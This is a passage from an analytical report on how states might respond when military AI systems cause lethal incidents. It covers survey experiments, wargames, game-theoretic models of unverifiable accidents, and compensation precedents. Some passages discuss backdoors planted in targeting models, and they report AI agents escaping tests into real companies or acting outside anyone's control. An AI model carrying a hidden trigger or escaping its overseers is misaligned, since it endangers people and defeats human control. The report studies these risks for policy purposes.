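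A saboteur that wanted credit could sometimes prove its claim. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the company that planted the backdoor can use its key to prove that it trained the model, without revealing the key. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project to deter it could use such a proof to show that the failure was no accident. But this works only if the saboteur controlled the training. The proof also shows only that whoever offers it has the key, which they could have stolen or received from an ally.

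### When finding a compromise makes war more likely

Discovering the backdoor could make the crisis worse. A's patrol vessels probably share the same model, so a backdoor in one would cast doubt on all of them. A may also be unable to prove that a replacement is clean. CSET thinks this kind of doubt could push leaders to escalate if war seems close. A's leaders might decide to strike while their other weapons still work, or conclude that B planted the backdoor to prepare an attack.

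Doubt could also have the opposite effect, because a navy that distrusts its own weapons has a reason to avoid a fight. That seems more likely when leaders think they can postpone a war, which may be why CSET limits its argument to cases where war already seems close. CSET presents its argument as a possible scenario, not something that has happened.

A could mistake a false alarm for sabotage. If it screened 40 clean models with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them, it would get two false alarms on average. Engineers could spend months checking them in peacetime, but in a crisis A's leaders might hear only that somebody had sabotaged two of their weapons.

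CSET wants militaries to have safeguards that detect compromises, but also recommends that the United States commit to restraint in attacking other countries' AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. B could not easily verify such a promise, because a hidden backdoor would leave little evidence. Still, a saboteur has its own reason for restraint because, as CSET warns, interfering with a rival's AI can cause unforeseen failures. For example, the pattern that triggers a backdoor in a targeting model might appear by chance, perhaps on one of the saboteur's own ships.

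## How officials and the public react to machine errors: wargames and survey experiments

If State A convinces State B that the patrol vessel fired on the frigate by mistake, B must still decide whether to retaliate for the deaths of eleven of its sailors. Surveys and wargames offer some evidence on what B might do, and suggest that people may forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's.

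### Less forgiveness for a rival's machine

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* says that national security experts may be more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown. It adds that, after an AI error, they may retaliate mostly to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

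The evidence very probably comes from *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which reports two survey experiments on American national security experts. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In this story, a rival killed American troops in an accident that involved an AI-enabled weapon in one version and only human operators in the other. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted after the AI accident.

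This comparison doesn't show that most of the experts wanted to strike back, because they could have opposed retaliation in both cases and opposed it less strongly after the AI accident. The result is still discouraging for State A. The experts were judging an accident, not a suspected attack, so even complete proof of a malfunction might not satisfy B.

The experts' motive is less certain than Just Security implies. Shulman's profile of Erik Lin-Greenberg, *Of Arms and Algorithms*, quotes him as thinking that the experts may be angry at a rival for letting a machine make a life-or-death decision. That is his interpretation of the result, and the experts may have had other reasons, including more calculated ones.

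An expert might fear a repeat, since every vessel of the same type runs the same faulty software, while a careless officer is only one person. Or the expert might want someone to answer for the deaths. India could dismiss three officers after the BrahMos launch, but when a machine fires by itself, there may be nobody to hold responsible except the government that deployed it. If B mainly fears another shot, A can reassure it by recalling the other vessels, but a recall may do little to calm B if it is angry that A let a machine decide when to fire. Researchers could test which motive is stronger by adding a version of the scenario in which the rival has already withdrawn the weapon.

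If people punish delegation to machines, a government also has a reason to hide it. State A could say that a sailor on shore had pressed the wrong button. Rivals cannot readily verify whether an uncrewed system is under remote control or acting autonomously, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). If State A blames a sailor, State B may be more forgiving, but A can then hardly show B how it has repaired the software.

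### Who gets the blame

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) is the study that comes closest to the opposite result. Its three survey experiments, on a representative sample of the American public, varied how much of the decision a machine made. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less if the machine had more autonomy. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was.

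Both studies can be right. An operator with less control deserves less blame, but somebody else may get more. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments, found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. If that also happens in war, people will excuse the operator and blame the government that relied on the machine. Zwald and colleagues' respondents were also presumably thinking of their own country's forces, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked about a rival's.

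The same book found that people judge humans more severely than machines for unfair treatment, mostly because they attribute different intentions to the two. The experts' answers suggest that a weapon doesn't get the same leniency, although it cannot act out of malice. This may be because the experts were judging the government's decision to use the weapon, which was intentional even though the deaths were not.

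Most of this evidence is American, and a Chinese government might react differently. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They varied what people read about the risk of misidentifying targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. This suggests that Americans are not unusual in how they respond to the risk of targeting errors. However, the experiment measured support for using such weapons, not the wish to retaliate after a rival's weapon fails.

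*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, found that 54% of Americans were very concerned about AI errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene, including 61% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. A president whose sailors had died because of a rival's autonomous weapon would therefore answer to a public already wary of such weapons.

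People may also blame AI when it was not the cause. After the American strike on an Iranian school in 2026, which killed at least 175 people, some speculated that Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for defence work, was partly responsible. Lawfare links this speculation to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department days earlier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed people, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it counts as human error. A state could therefore face anger for delegating tasks to AI even if the AI had worked correctly.

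### More caution about one's own machine

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also varied whether AI or people had analysed the intelligence for the experts' own side. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had done the analysis.

Whyte found similar caution in two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University. Some participants had no AI, some used it as an aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to decide. The last group hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Those who used AI as an aid behaved much more as decision-makers traditionally do in a crisis.

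This may help explain why American forces came so close to boarding the Chinese ship, since the report did not look like a chatbot's work. Officials learned about the AI at the same time as they discovered that the cargo claim was false, which alone was reason enough to cancel the boarding, so the case doesn't show that learning about the AI changed anyone's mind. Still, labelling such reports would take very little effort, and the experiments suggest that officers would examine labelled reports more carefully.

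Caution has a drawback if the intelligence is correct, because the captain of B's second frigate could use up the minute available just by asking for more evidence.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

Unlike the experts in the survey experiment, who knew what kind of accident they were judging, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know who was behind the attack they faced. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers.

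The game began after a cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible.

Their answers depended mainly on whom they suspected:

- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
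- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about those would push them towards more aggressive action. Pakistan was in a better position in 2022, since no other missiles followed the first.

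In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. They looked for ways to attack the agents and to cooperate with other governments, including China's. All four groups thought a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

The players asked for better ways to find out who owned an AI agent and, separately, whether its attack was an accident. These answers could suggest different responses. If an agent had escaped from a test in a Chinese laboratory, its origin would suggest treating the attack as an act of war, but the lack of intent would suggest cooperation. The list of preferred responses doesn't cover that case. The case is realistic, since American models broke out of tests and into real companies a year later.

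The exercise also made the decision easier than it would be in a real crisis, because the organizers told the players in the second round what had caused the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI volunteered that information. After 26 deaths, Beijing might not volunteer it to Washington, and Washington might not believe Beijing if it did.

### Crewed and uncrewed forces in a crisis

An older wargame, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), suggests a different reason why a rival might not excuse an autonomous weapon's mistake. Players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A government that gives its weapons more autonomy to show resolve knowingly accepts a greater risk of an unintended shot. If a weapon then fires by mistake, the government can truthfully say it did not order the shot, but its rival may still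 blame it for risking other people's lives.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. The game predates today's AI agents, so as a guide to technology it is now mainly of historical interest, but the use of autonomy as a signal depends less on how capable the machines are.

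Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later tabletop exercise on uncrewed forces that CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, and the Hoover researcher Jacquelyn Schneider set it in the South China Sea, six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States had sent an aircraft carrier group to help the Philippines resist Chinese incursions, and both the United States and China had deployed many drones, uncrewed ships and small submarines. Experts used the scenario to assess safety rules that the United States might declare alone or negotiate with China.

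The experts thought the United States should adopt such rules even if China rejected or broke them. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its machines that way anyway, and that predictable American machines would reduce the risk of accidents even if Chinese machines were erratic.

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) reports that the exercises suggested confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could contribute to stability. CNAS likewise warns that one or both sides may set the rules aside, because uncrewed systems can serve as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Destroying a drone is more forceful than a protest but kills nobody, so a leader who wants to look firm without starting a war may prefer it to shooting at a ship.

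The rules could still prevent the accident that starts a crisis. But attacking a drone as a limited step of escalation works only if the rival can tell that the attack was deliberate. If state A sinks one of state B's drones as a warning and B thinks the drone hit a rock, the warning fails. An accidental collision may also look like a warning that calls for a response. The more often states use drones to send signals, the harder it becomes for them to dismiss a drone accident.

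### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Lin-Greenberg told Shulman that the United States chose not to retaliate with military strikes when Russia and Iran shot down American drones, but would have if people had died. It nearly did retaliate in June 2019. After Iran shot down a large surveillance drone, President Trump approved strikes, then called them off. He said they would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

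The restraint after such losses need not conflict with the experts' harshness towards AI accidents, because the restraint depends on what the victim lost and the harshness depends on how the offender made the mistake.

| | The victim lost people | The victim lost only a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A person made the mistake | Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were more forgiving than after an AI accident | Probably the easiest case to forgive, since the United States held back even after deliberate shootdowns |
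| A machine made the mistake | The same experts thought retaliation was more deserved | Little direct evidence, though the lack of deaths should help |

State A's patrol vessel falls into the worst of these four cases, because an autonomous weapon killed a human crew. If B's frigate had also been uncrewed, B would probably have tolerated the loss much more easily, just as the lack of crews helped keep the drone incursions into NATO countries from escalating.

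Risking machines instead of people can also encourage states to take more chances. Shugart calls this a possible stability-instability paradox, in which machines make "bloodless violence" more common but also make it easier to back down. The total danger depends on how much more often incidents happen. Suppose two navies have two dangerous encounters a year between crewed ships, each with a 5% chance of killing someone. Switching largely to uncrewed vessels cuts that chance to 1%, but commanders become bolder and have 20 encounters a year. The expected number of deadly incidents doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. Machines would also cause some of those deaths, and the experts found such deaths harder to forgive.

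### When AI models play the leaders

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. This happened at least once in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. Models could tell the other side about an accident, and the game prompted them to consider it, but they did not.

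Their opponents tended to blame character. When a rival's actions did not match its signals, one opponent concluded that the rival was unreliable and did not consider a mechanical failure. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their intentions or character and overlook their circumstances. The opponents had some excuse, since nobody had told them of an accident and a state would usually disclose one, as India eventually did in 2022.

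*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. Its title accurately reports the study's results, and the critique argues that this should make readers suspicious. The objection is good because the rules of the game determined how often accidents happened. The games are therefore poor evidence of how likely an accidental nuclear war is, though they may still show how these models interpret an unexplained escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. Armed forces that use a language model to interpret a rival's behaviour should test whether it ever considers malfunction as an explanation.

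### How well surveys and games predict decisions

Survey experiments are good at isolating the effect of one detail because participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of a scenario. They also make that detail unusually prominent. Participants who read a short scenario about an AI-enabled weapon know from the start that AI was involved, while real officials may learn this late, as they did with the Chinese ship, or argue about it for months.

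Survey respondents also answer alone and risk nothing. A president hears from generals, diplomats and allies, and has to consider that the rival may strike back. This probably makes real leaders less willing to retaliate than surveys suggest, at least against a nuclear power, although public anger could make them more willing.

The results may also be out of date. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published theirs in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and opinions have moved quickly since. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* is a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that many respondents had revised their own predictions in the past few months. The survey closed before the incidents in which AI models broke out of tests, and Tkeshelashvili was sure that these would have influenced the answers.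 They could have made experts angrier about careless deployment, or more willing to believe that an AI accident really was an accident.

Wargames add discussion and time pressure, but four runs of one scenario cannot show how often a real government would choose war. Smith and colleagues use theirs mainly to find out what information and plans officials would want, a more realistic aim. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), combines wargames with survey experiments. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI.

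Another weakness is that wargames rely on stand-ins for the rival's leaders. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist recalls playing a Chinese general in a Hoover Institution game in Washington, alongside political staffers and China specialists. Such players may know a great deal about Beijing, but they can only guess how its leaders would react to a fatal American malfunction. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" for the nuclear case, because no simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis.

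Real incidents support the effect concerning drone losses much better than the one concerning accidental killings by autonomous weapons. The United States has repeatedly absorbed the loss of drones to rivals, but no publicly known case has tested how a government responds when a rival's autonomous weapon kills its soldiers by accident. In the closest precedent, in March 2003 during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Britain investigated and did not retaliate, but it was fighting alongside the United States and had no reason to suspect an American attack.

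## Can cooperation survive accidents that nobody can verify?

Britain could forgive the Patriot battery's mistake because it trusted the United States. Rivals lack that trust, but they expect to deal with each other again, and State B's response to one incident affects whether State A will later risk an attack disguised as an accident. Suppose the two states have so far notified each other of accidents, explained them and not retaliated. This accident cooperation benefits both, but B sees only the incidents, not A's intentions. Game theorists call this a repeated game with imperfect monitoring.

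### Price wars without cheaters

The standard model, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel whose firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean weak demand or secret overproduction. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce freely for a fixed time and then return to the agreed limits.

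In this model nobody cheats, and every firm knows it. Price wars break out only because demand is sometimes weak. The firms must still fight them, because if they ignored low prices, any firm could overproduce without being punished. In an illustration with numbers close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

For States A and B, an incident corresponds to the low price, an accident corresponds to weak demand, and a disguised attack corresponds to overproduction. Suspending cooperation corresponds to the price war.

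### When a disguised attack does not pay

The condition for cooperation needs a few quantities:

- a is the chance that A's systems cause an accident in a given year.
- g is what A gains from a disguised attack.
- p is the chance that a disguised attack draws punishment, and q the chance that a real accident does. Good evidence makes q much smaller than p. If B cannot tell the two apart, they are equal.
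- L is what the punishment costs A.
- δ is the weight on the future. A benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit now.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only A's systems cause incidents, that there is at most one a year, and that A decides each January whether to attack. If A holds back, it faces punishment with probability aq. If it attacks, the probability is p. Punishment starts the following year, so an attack does not pay as long as

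g ≤ δ(p − aq)L

An honest A still pays a price, because B sometimes punishes real accidents. On average this costs A δaqL a year.

Even if B has no useful evidence, so that q equals p, the right-hand side is δp(1 − a)L, which is still positive. An attack adds an incident in a year that would probably have had none, so B can deter attacks by responding to incidents without learning their cause. Cooperation therefore doesn't strictly require verification, provided accidents are rare.

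The cost of punishment depends on how much A values cooperation. If cooperation is worth b a year and B suspends it for T years, then L = (1 − δᵀ)V, where V is the present value of the whole arrangement to A:

V = b / (1 − δ + δaq(1 − δᵀ))

More accidents lower V, so A has less to lose from a suspension and B's threat becomes weaker.

### An example with numbers

Suppose cooperation is worth $10 billion a year to A, a suspension lasts two years, and δ is 0.9. A would gain $6 billion from a disguised attack, which would be punished 60% of the time. The table varies the accident rate and the quality of the evidence.

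| Chance of an accident per year | Chance that an accident draws punishment | Largest gain the threat can deter | Yearly cost to an honest A | Does the $6 billion attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $9.6 billion | $0.3 billion | No |
| 50% | 20% | $7.3 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| 10% | 50% | $8.7 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| 50% | 50% | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion | Yes |

Cooperation survives frequent accidents or weak evidence alone, but it breaks down when the two occur together.

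In the last row, B could deter the attack by suspending cooperation for four years instead of two. But real accidents would then trigger suspensions so often that the two states would cooperate only about half the time. If the evidence is as weak as in that row and the chance of an accident rises above two in three, even a permanent suspension does not deter the attack.

Impatience can have the same effect. If δ falls to 0.5, the largest gain that the threat can deter in the first row drops from $9.6 billion to $4.3 billion, even though accidents in that row are rare and the evidence is good. Leaders who expect a war soon, or expect to lose office, may discount the future that heavily, so cooperation over accidents is most fragile in a crisis, when both sides most need it.

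Two of Green and Porter's assumptions don't fit states well. Their firms all see the same price, so everyone knows when a price war has started and why. But B's radar tracks and A's logs are separate and secret, so an honest A may mistake a suspension for unprovoked hostility. The model also requires B to punish A even while believing that A is innocent. A minister would have trouble explaining that to a parliament, but if B stops punishing incidents because all of them so far have been accidents, the next one may be deliberate.

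### More than one suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers, and assumes that the defender retaliates only when it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. The defender sees a signal, such as the language of malicious code, and may make any of three errors: it may perceive an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker.

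The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only if the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. Deterrence can't be perfect under this rule as long as somebody would gain from an unpunished attack. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would never retaliate and attacking would be safe.

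When a defender becomes more suspicious of one state, other states are more likely to attack. If State C becomes more aggressive, the defender will more readily blame C for any attack it detects and is less likely to retaliate against State D, so D attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues see this in the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities say Russian military intelligence carried out through North Korean internet addresses. Their model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate states that are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

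A state can come close to punishing the wrong suspect. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, it suspected Iraq of intrusions into US military computers. It traced the intrusions to Abu Dhabi and sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### How better detection can weaken deterrence

In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran needs to be 75% sure before it retaliates. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and identifies the rest correctly. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and identifies the last third correctly. Israel attacks on 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one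 that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after both.

Iran then improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely than before to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

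Better evidence can make an attack more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States learns that some North Korean attacks contain a distinctive piece of code. If it finds the code, it is certain that North Korea attacked. But an attack that comes from a North Korean server and lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. In the paper's example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

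Baliga and colleagues chose these numbers to show that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. The reversals also require attackers to have some idea of what the defender can detect. The model ends once the defender has retaliated, so it doesn't cover what happens if an innocent state is hit and strikes back.

The paper's most useful result for accidents is that deterrence always improves when there are fewer false alarms, such as malfunctions that B mistakes for attacks. If A's vessels fail less often, an incident involving one of them is stronger evidence of an attack, so B is more willing to respond, and disguised attacks become riskier for A or anyone else to attempt. A lower accident rate also helped in every row of the repeated game's table. The drawback is that when a reliable machine does fail, hardly anyone will believe it was an accident.

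In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other adversaries. Their advice concerns uncertainty about who attacked, but B often knows whose vessel fired. Whether B is patient or aggressive then depends on what it believes about intent, which their model does not treat separately.

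### Limited punishment

One way to handle suspicious incidents that nobody can verify is to punish them temporarily. China did this after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. It suspended high-level military contacts and talks on non-proliferation and human rights, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for the US Congress (Dumbaugh 2000). It did not use force, and that November China and the United States signed a trade agreement.

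Game theory suggests that responding mildly to every incident is usually more wasteful than responding severely to a few, though it may seem fairer. *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist Pearce, who explains that milder punishment over a wider range of outcomes discriminates less well between good and bad behaviour. Suppose B wants just enough punishment to deter the $6 billion attack when the chance of an accident is 10%. If it punishes only incidents that look suspicious, as in the first row of the table, an honest A loses about $0.2 billion a year. If it punishes every incident, each punishment can be about a third smaller, but accidents are punished five times as often, so A loses about $0.7 billion a year.

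Any limit on punishment also leaves some attacks profitable. The threat of a two-year suspension won't deter a disguised attack worth $12 billion to A. B could threaten a harsher punishment, but then a false alarm might start a war.

Reducing the temptation to disguise an attack as an accident is safer than punishing suspected attacks more harshly. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best by giving up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. Rival states could similarly keep their armed uncrewed vessels further apart. Their navies would lose some freedom of movement, but a fatal "malfunction" would be harder to stage.

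### Paying for every incident

A state could also agree to pay for any harm its systems do, whatever the cause. B would not have to judge whether the harm was intended. With a 10% chance of an accident, a payment of about $6.7 billion per incident would remove the profit from the $6 billion attack. An honest A would expect to pay $0.7 billion a year. That is more than it would expect to lose under a two-year suspension, but B would receive the money, whereas both sides lose from a suspension. A would also have a reason to build safer vessels.

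The main advantage is that both sides can see whether A has paid, so B can suspend cooperation over a missed payment without any risk of punishing A for an accident. Payments work even in the last row of the table, where suspensions failed, though the payment would have to rise to $12 billion.

The United States has twice made payments over lethal mistakes that the other side considered deliberate. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for a hostile warplane. Iran's foreign minister called the shooting a "premeditated act of aggression" at the UN Security Council. Vice-President George Bush replied that he would not dignify the charge with a response and called the shooting a "terrible human tragedy" for which Iran shared responsibility (The Christian Science Monitor's *US and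 Iran talk tough at UN*).

A year later, the United States was offering the families *ex gratia* payments, which admit no legal obligation (US Department of Justice, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries*, 1989). By then Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996 for $131.8 million, which also covered other Iranian claims. The settlement included $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 per victim.

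The *Settlement Agreement*, published by the International Court of Justice, expresses deep regret, rules out its use as a precedent and does not mention intent. None of the money was to go to Iran's government, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Thirty years after the settlement, Iranian state media still call the shooting deliberate, as in Press TV's *‘Unforgivable crime’* (2026).

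The embassy bombing followed a similar course. Washington blamed a targeting error, but China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, said that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake (CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*). The money took less time:

| Payment | Amount | Agreed | How the payer or recipient described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for 3 dead and 27 injured | $4.5 million | July 1999 | "Voluntary humanitarian payment", according to Washington |
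| United States, for the embassy | $28 million, subject to approval by Congress | December 1999 | Compensation for an internationally wrongful act, according to Beijing |
| China, for American missions that rioters damaged | $2.87 million, once the United States had paid the $28 million | December 1999 | Compensation for property damage |

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reached Agreement on Compensation for the Bombing* (2000) shows that Beijing still demanded severe punishment of the perpetrators when it announced the $28 million in compensation. According to Dumbaugh, the agreement presumed that China would make no further demands for an explanation, an apology or punishment. China repeated its demand for punishment in April 2000.

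These cases show that two governments can agree on compensation without agreeing on intent. They are much weaker evidence that liability would deter anyone. The payment to the Iranian heirs was less than the price of a modern fighter jet, too little to matter much to a state planning a serious attack. The United States also negotiated both payments after the incidents and insisted that it owed nothing. To deter attacks, a rule would have to set large payments in advance. If it required payment for every incident, paying would at least not be an admission of guilt.

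Liability also doesn't stop a rich state from attacking and paying the compensation if the attack is worth more to it than the payment. And it gives the potential victim a reason to cause incidents. If A has to pay whenever its vessel misfires, B could profit by sending the vessel false signals. To get its money back, A would have to prove that B induced the malfunction.

### Signals that a guilty state would avoid

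An innocent A might try to convince B by doing something that a guilty state would find too expensive. In the first row of the table, a suspension costs A about $18 billion. Suppose that opening the vessel's records would cost an innocent A $8 billion in lost secrets, but a guilty A $25 billion, because the records also contain its orders. Only the innocent state would open them. In general, the signal works if

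cost to an innocent state < punishment avoided < cost to a guilty state

The middle term explains why states often refuse to open their records. If B is likely to punish A only mildly, an innocent A will prefer to accept the punishment and keep its secrets, as India did after the BrahMos launch. If the punishment is likely to be catastrophic, a guilty A may forge its records and then open them too. Disclosure is therefore most informative after incidents of moderate severity.

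Grounding a fleet is weaker evidence that an incident was an accident, because a guilty navy loses as much from missed patrols as an innocent one. A guilty state loses more only if it was planning another attack. But whether A is planning another attack is what B most needs to know when it decides whether to shoot first. B can also check that the vessels stay in port without access to A's software.

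American officials knew in 1999 that words alone might not persuade Beijing. The CIA's *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (1999) records a meeting about how and when to present their findings and whom to send. Before the American envoy arrived, Zhang Zhongyun, a professor at China's Central Party School, said that no explanation could satisfy China. Zhang argued that if the bombing was intentional, the truth would be top secret and the Americans would invent an excuse, and that if it was a mistake, they should punish whoever was responsible (South China Morning Post's *Bombing account will not be truth*).

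The CIA eventually fired one officer and reprimanded six managers. China rejected this as well. The firing was weak evidence of an accident, since it came eleven months after the bombing and a guilty government could just as easily have fired a mid-level official as a scapegoat. Beijing may also have had its own reasons not to be convinced, in which case even a much stronger signal would have failed.

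As technology improves and navies claim more for their sensors and AI, their mistakes will become harder to believe. This difficulty arose in the Iran Air case. According to the United Nations record of a Security Council debate, one speaker said that the charge of deliberate attack rested on the assumption that the *Vincennes* could tell a fighter from a slower airliner. If A published a frank account of how often a system fails before any incident occurred, it would lose some prestige, but a later claim of malfunction would be easier to accept.

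Statements can sometimes be informative, even though B learned almost nothing from A's denial. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that statements that require no sacrifice can change what states believe about each other's intentions, in a model where a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first. A threat may be believable because it provokes such reactions, but a denial is meant to prevent them, so even a guilty state has good reason to make one.

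### Leaving the intent vague

Sometimes both sides are better off without the truth about intent, though all these remedies assume it would help. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals often help conceal each other's covert military actions to keep a limited war from growing. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea. Washington knew but kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war.

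A victim can use the word "accident" in the same way. If B publicly accuses A of murdering eleven sailors, B's voters may demand retaliation, and A may feel unable to back down. If B accepts the malfunction story, both governments can recall their ships without losing face. An agreement that does not mention intent, like the one on Iran Air 655, lets each side keep telling its own public what it believes.

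However, B would lose some of its ability to deter. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, B overlooks half of the incidents it would otherwise have punished. The chance of punishment for a disguised attack falls from 60% to 30%, and the largest gain that B can deter falls from $9.6 billion to $4.9 billion, so the $6 billion attack now pays. Once A notices this, it can keep probing with incidents small enough for B to excuse. Carson's examples are less exposed to this problem because the victim usually knew who was responsible and could respond in secret, whereas a government that can't tell an accident from an attack doesn't know whether there is anything to respond to.

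B could excuse a first incident on condition that A withdraws the faulty software until it has a repair that B can see tested. If the same "malfunction" then happens again, B has much better reason to doubt that it is an accident. This is a better rule than excusing a first incident but not a third, which treats accidents as independent. If A's systems had an independent 10% chance of an accident each year, accidents in three consecutive years would happen by chance only once in a thousand such periods. But accidents involving AI will often share a cause, because every vessel runs the same software and will repeat the same mistake until somebody corrects it.

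## Cold War incident agreements and the proposal to extend them to autonomous systems

State B would not have to judge A's intent if the two navies agreed in advance how their vessels must behave. B could then object to any breach, whatever A had meant by it. The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements in the early 1970s, while each was still planning for nuclear war with the other.

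### Notice before an explanation

The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 requires each side to tell the other immediately about an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also do all it can to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

The most useful word is "unexplained", because it lets a government give notice before it knows what went wrong. State A's ministry took three hours to announce a malfunction, and by then its engineers could hardly have ruled out sabotage. Under a similar rule, the ministry could have reported an unexplained shot within minutes.

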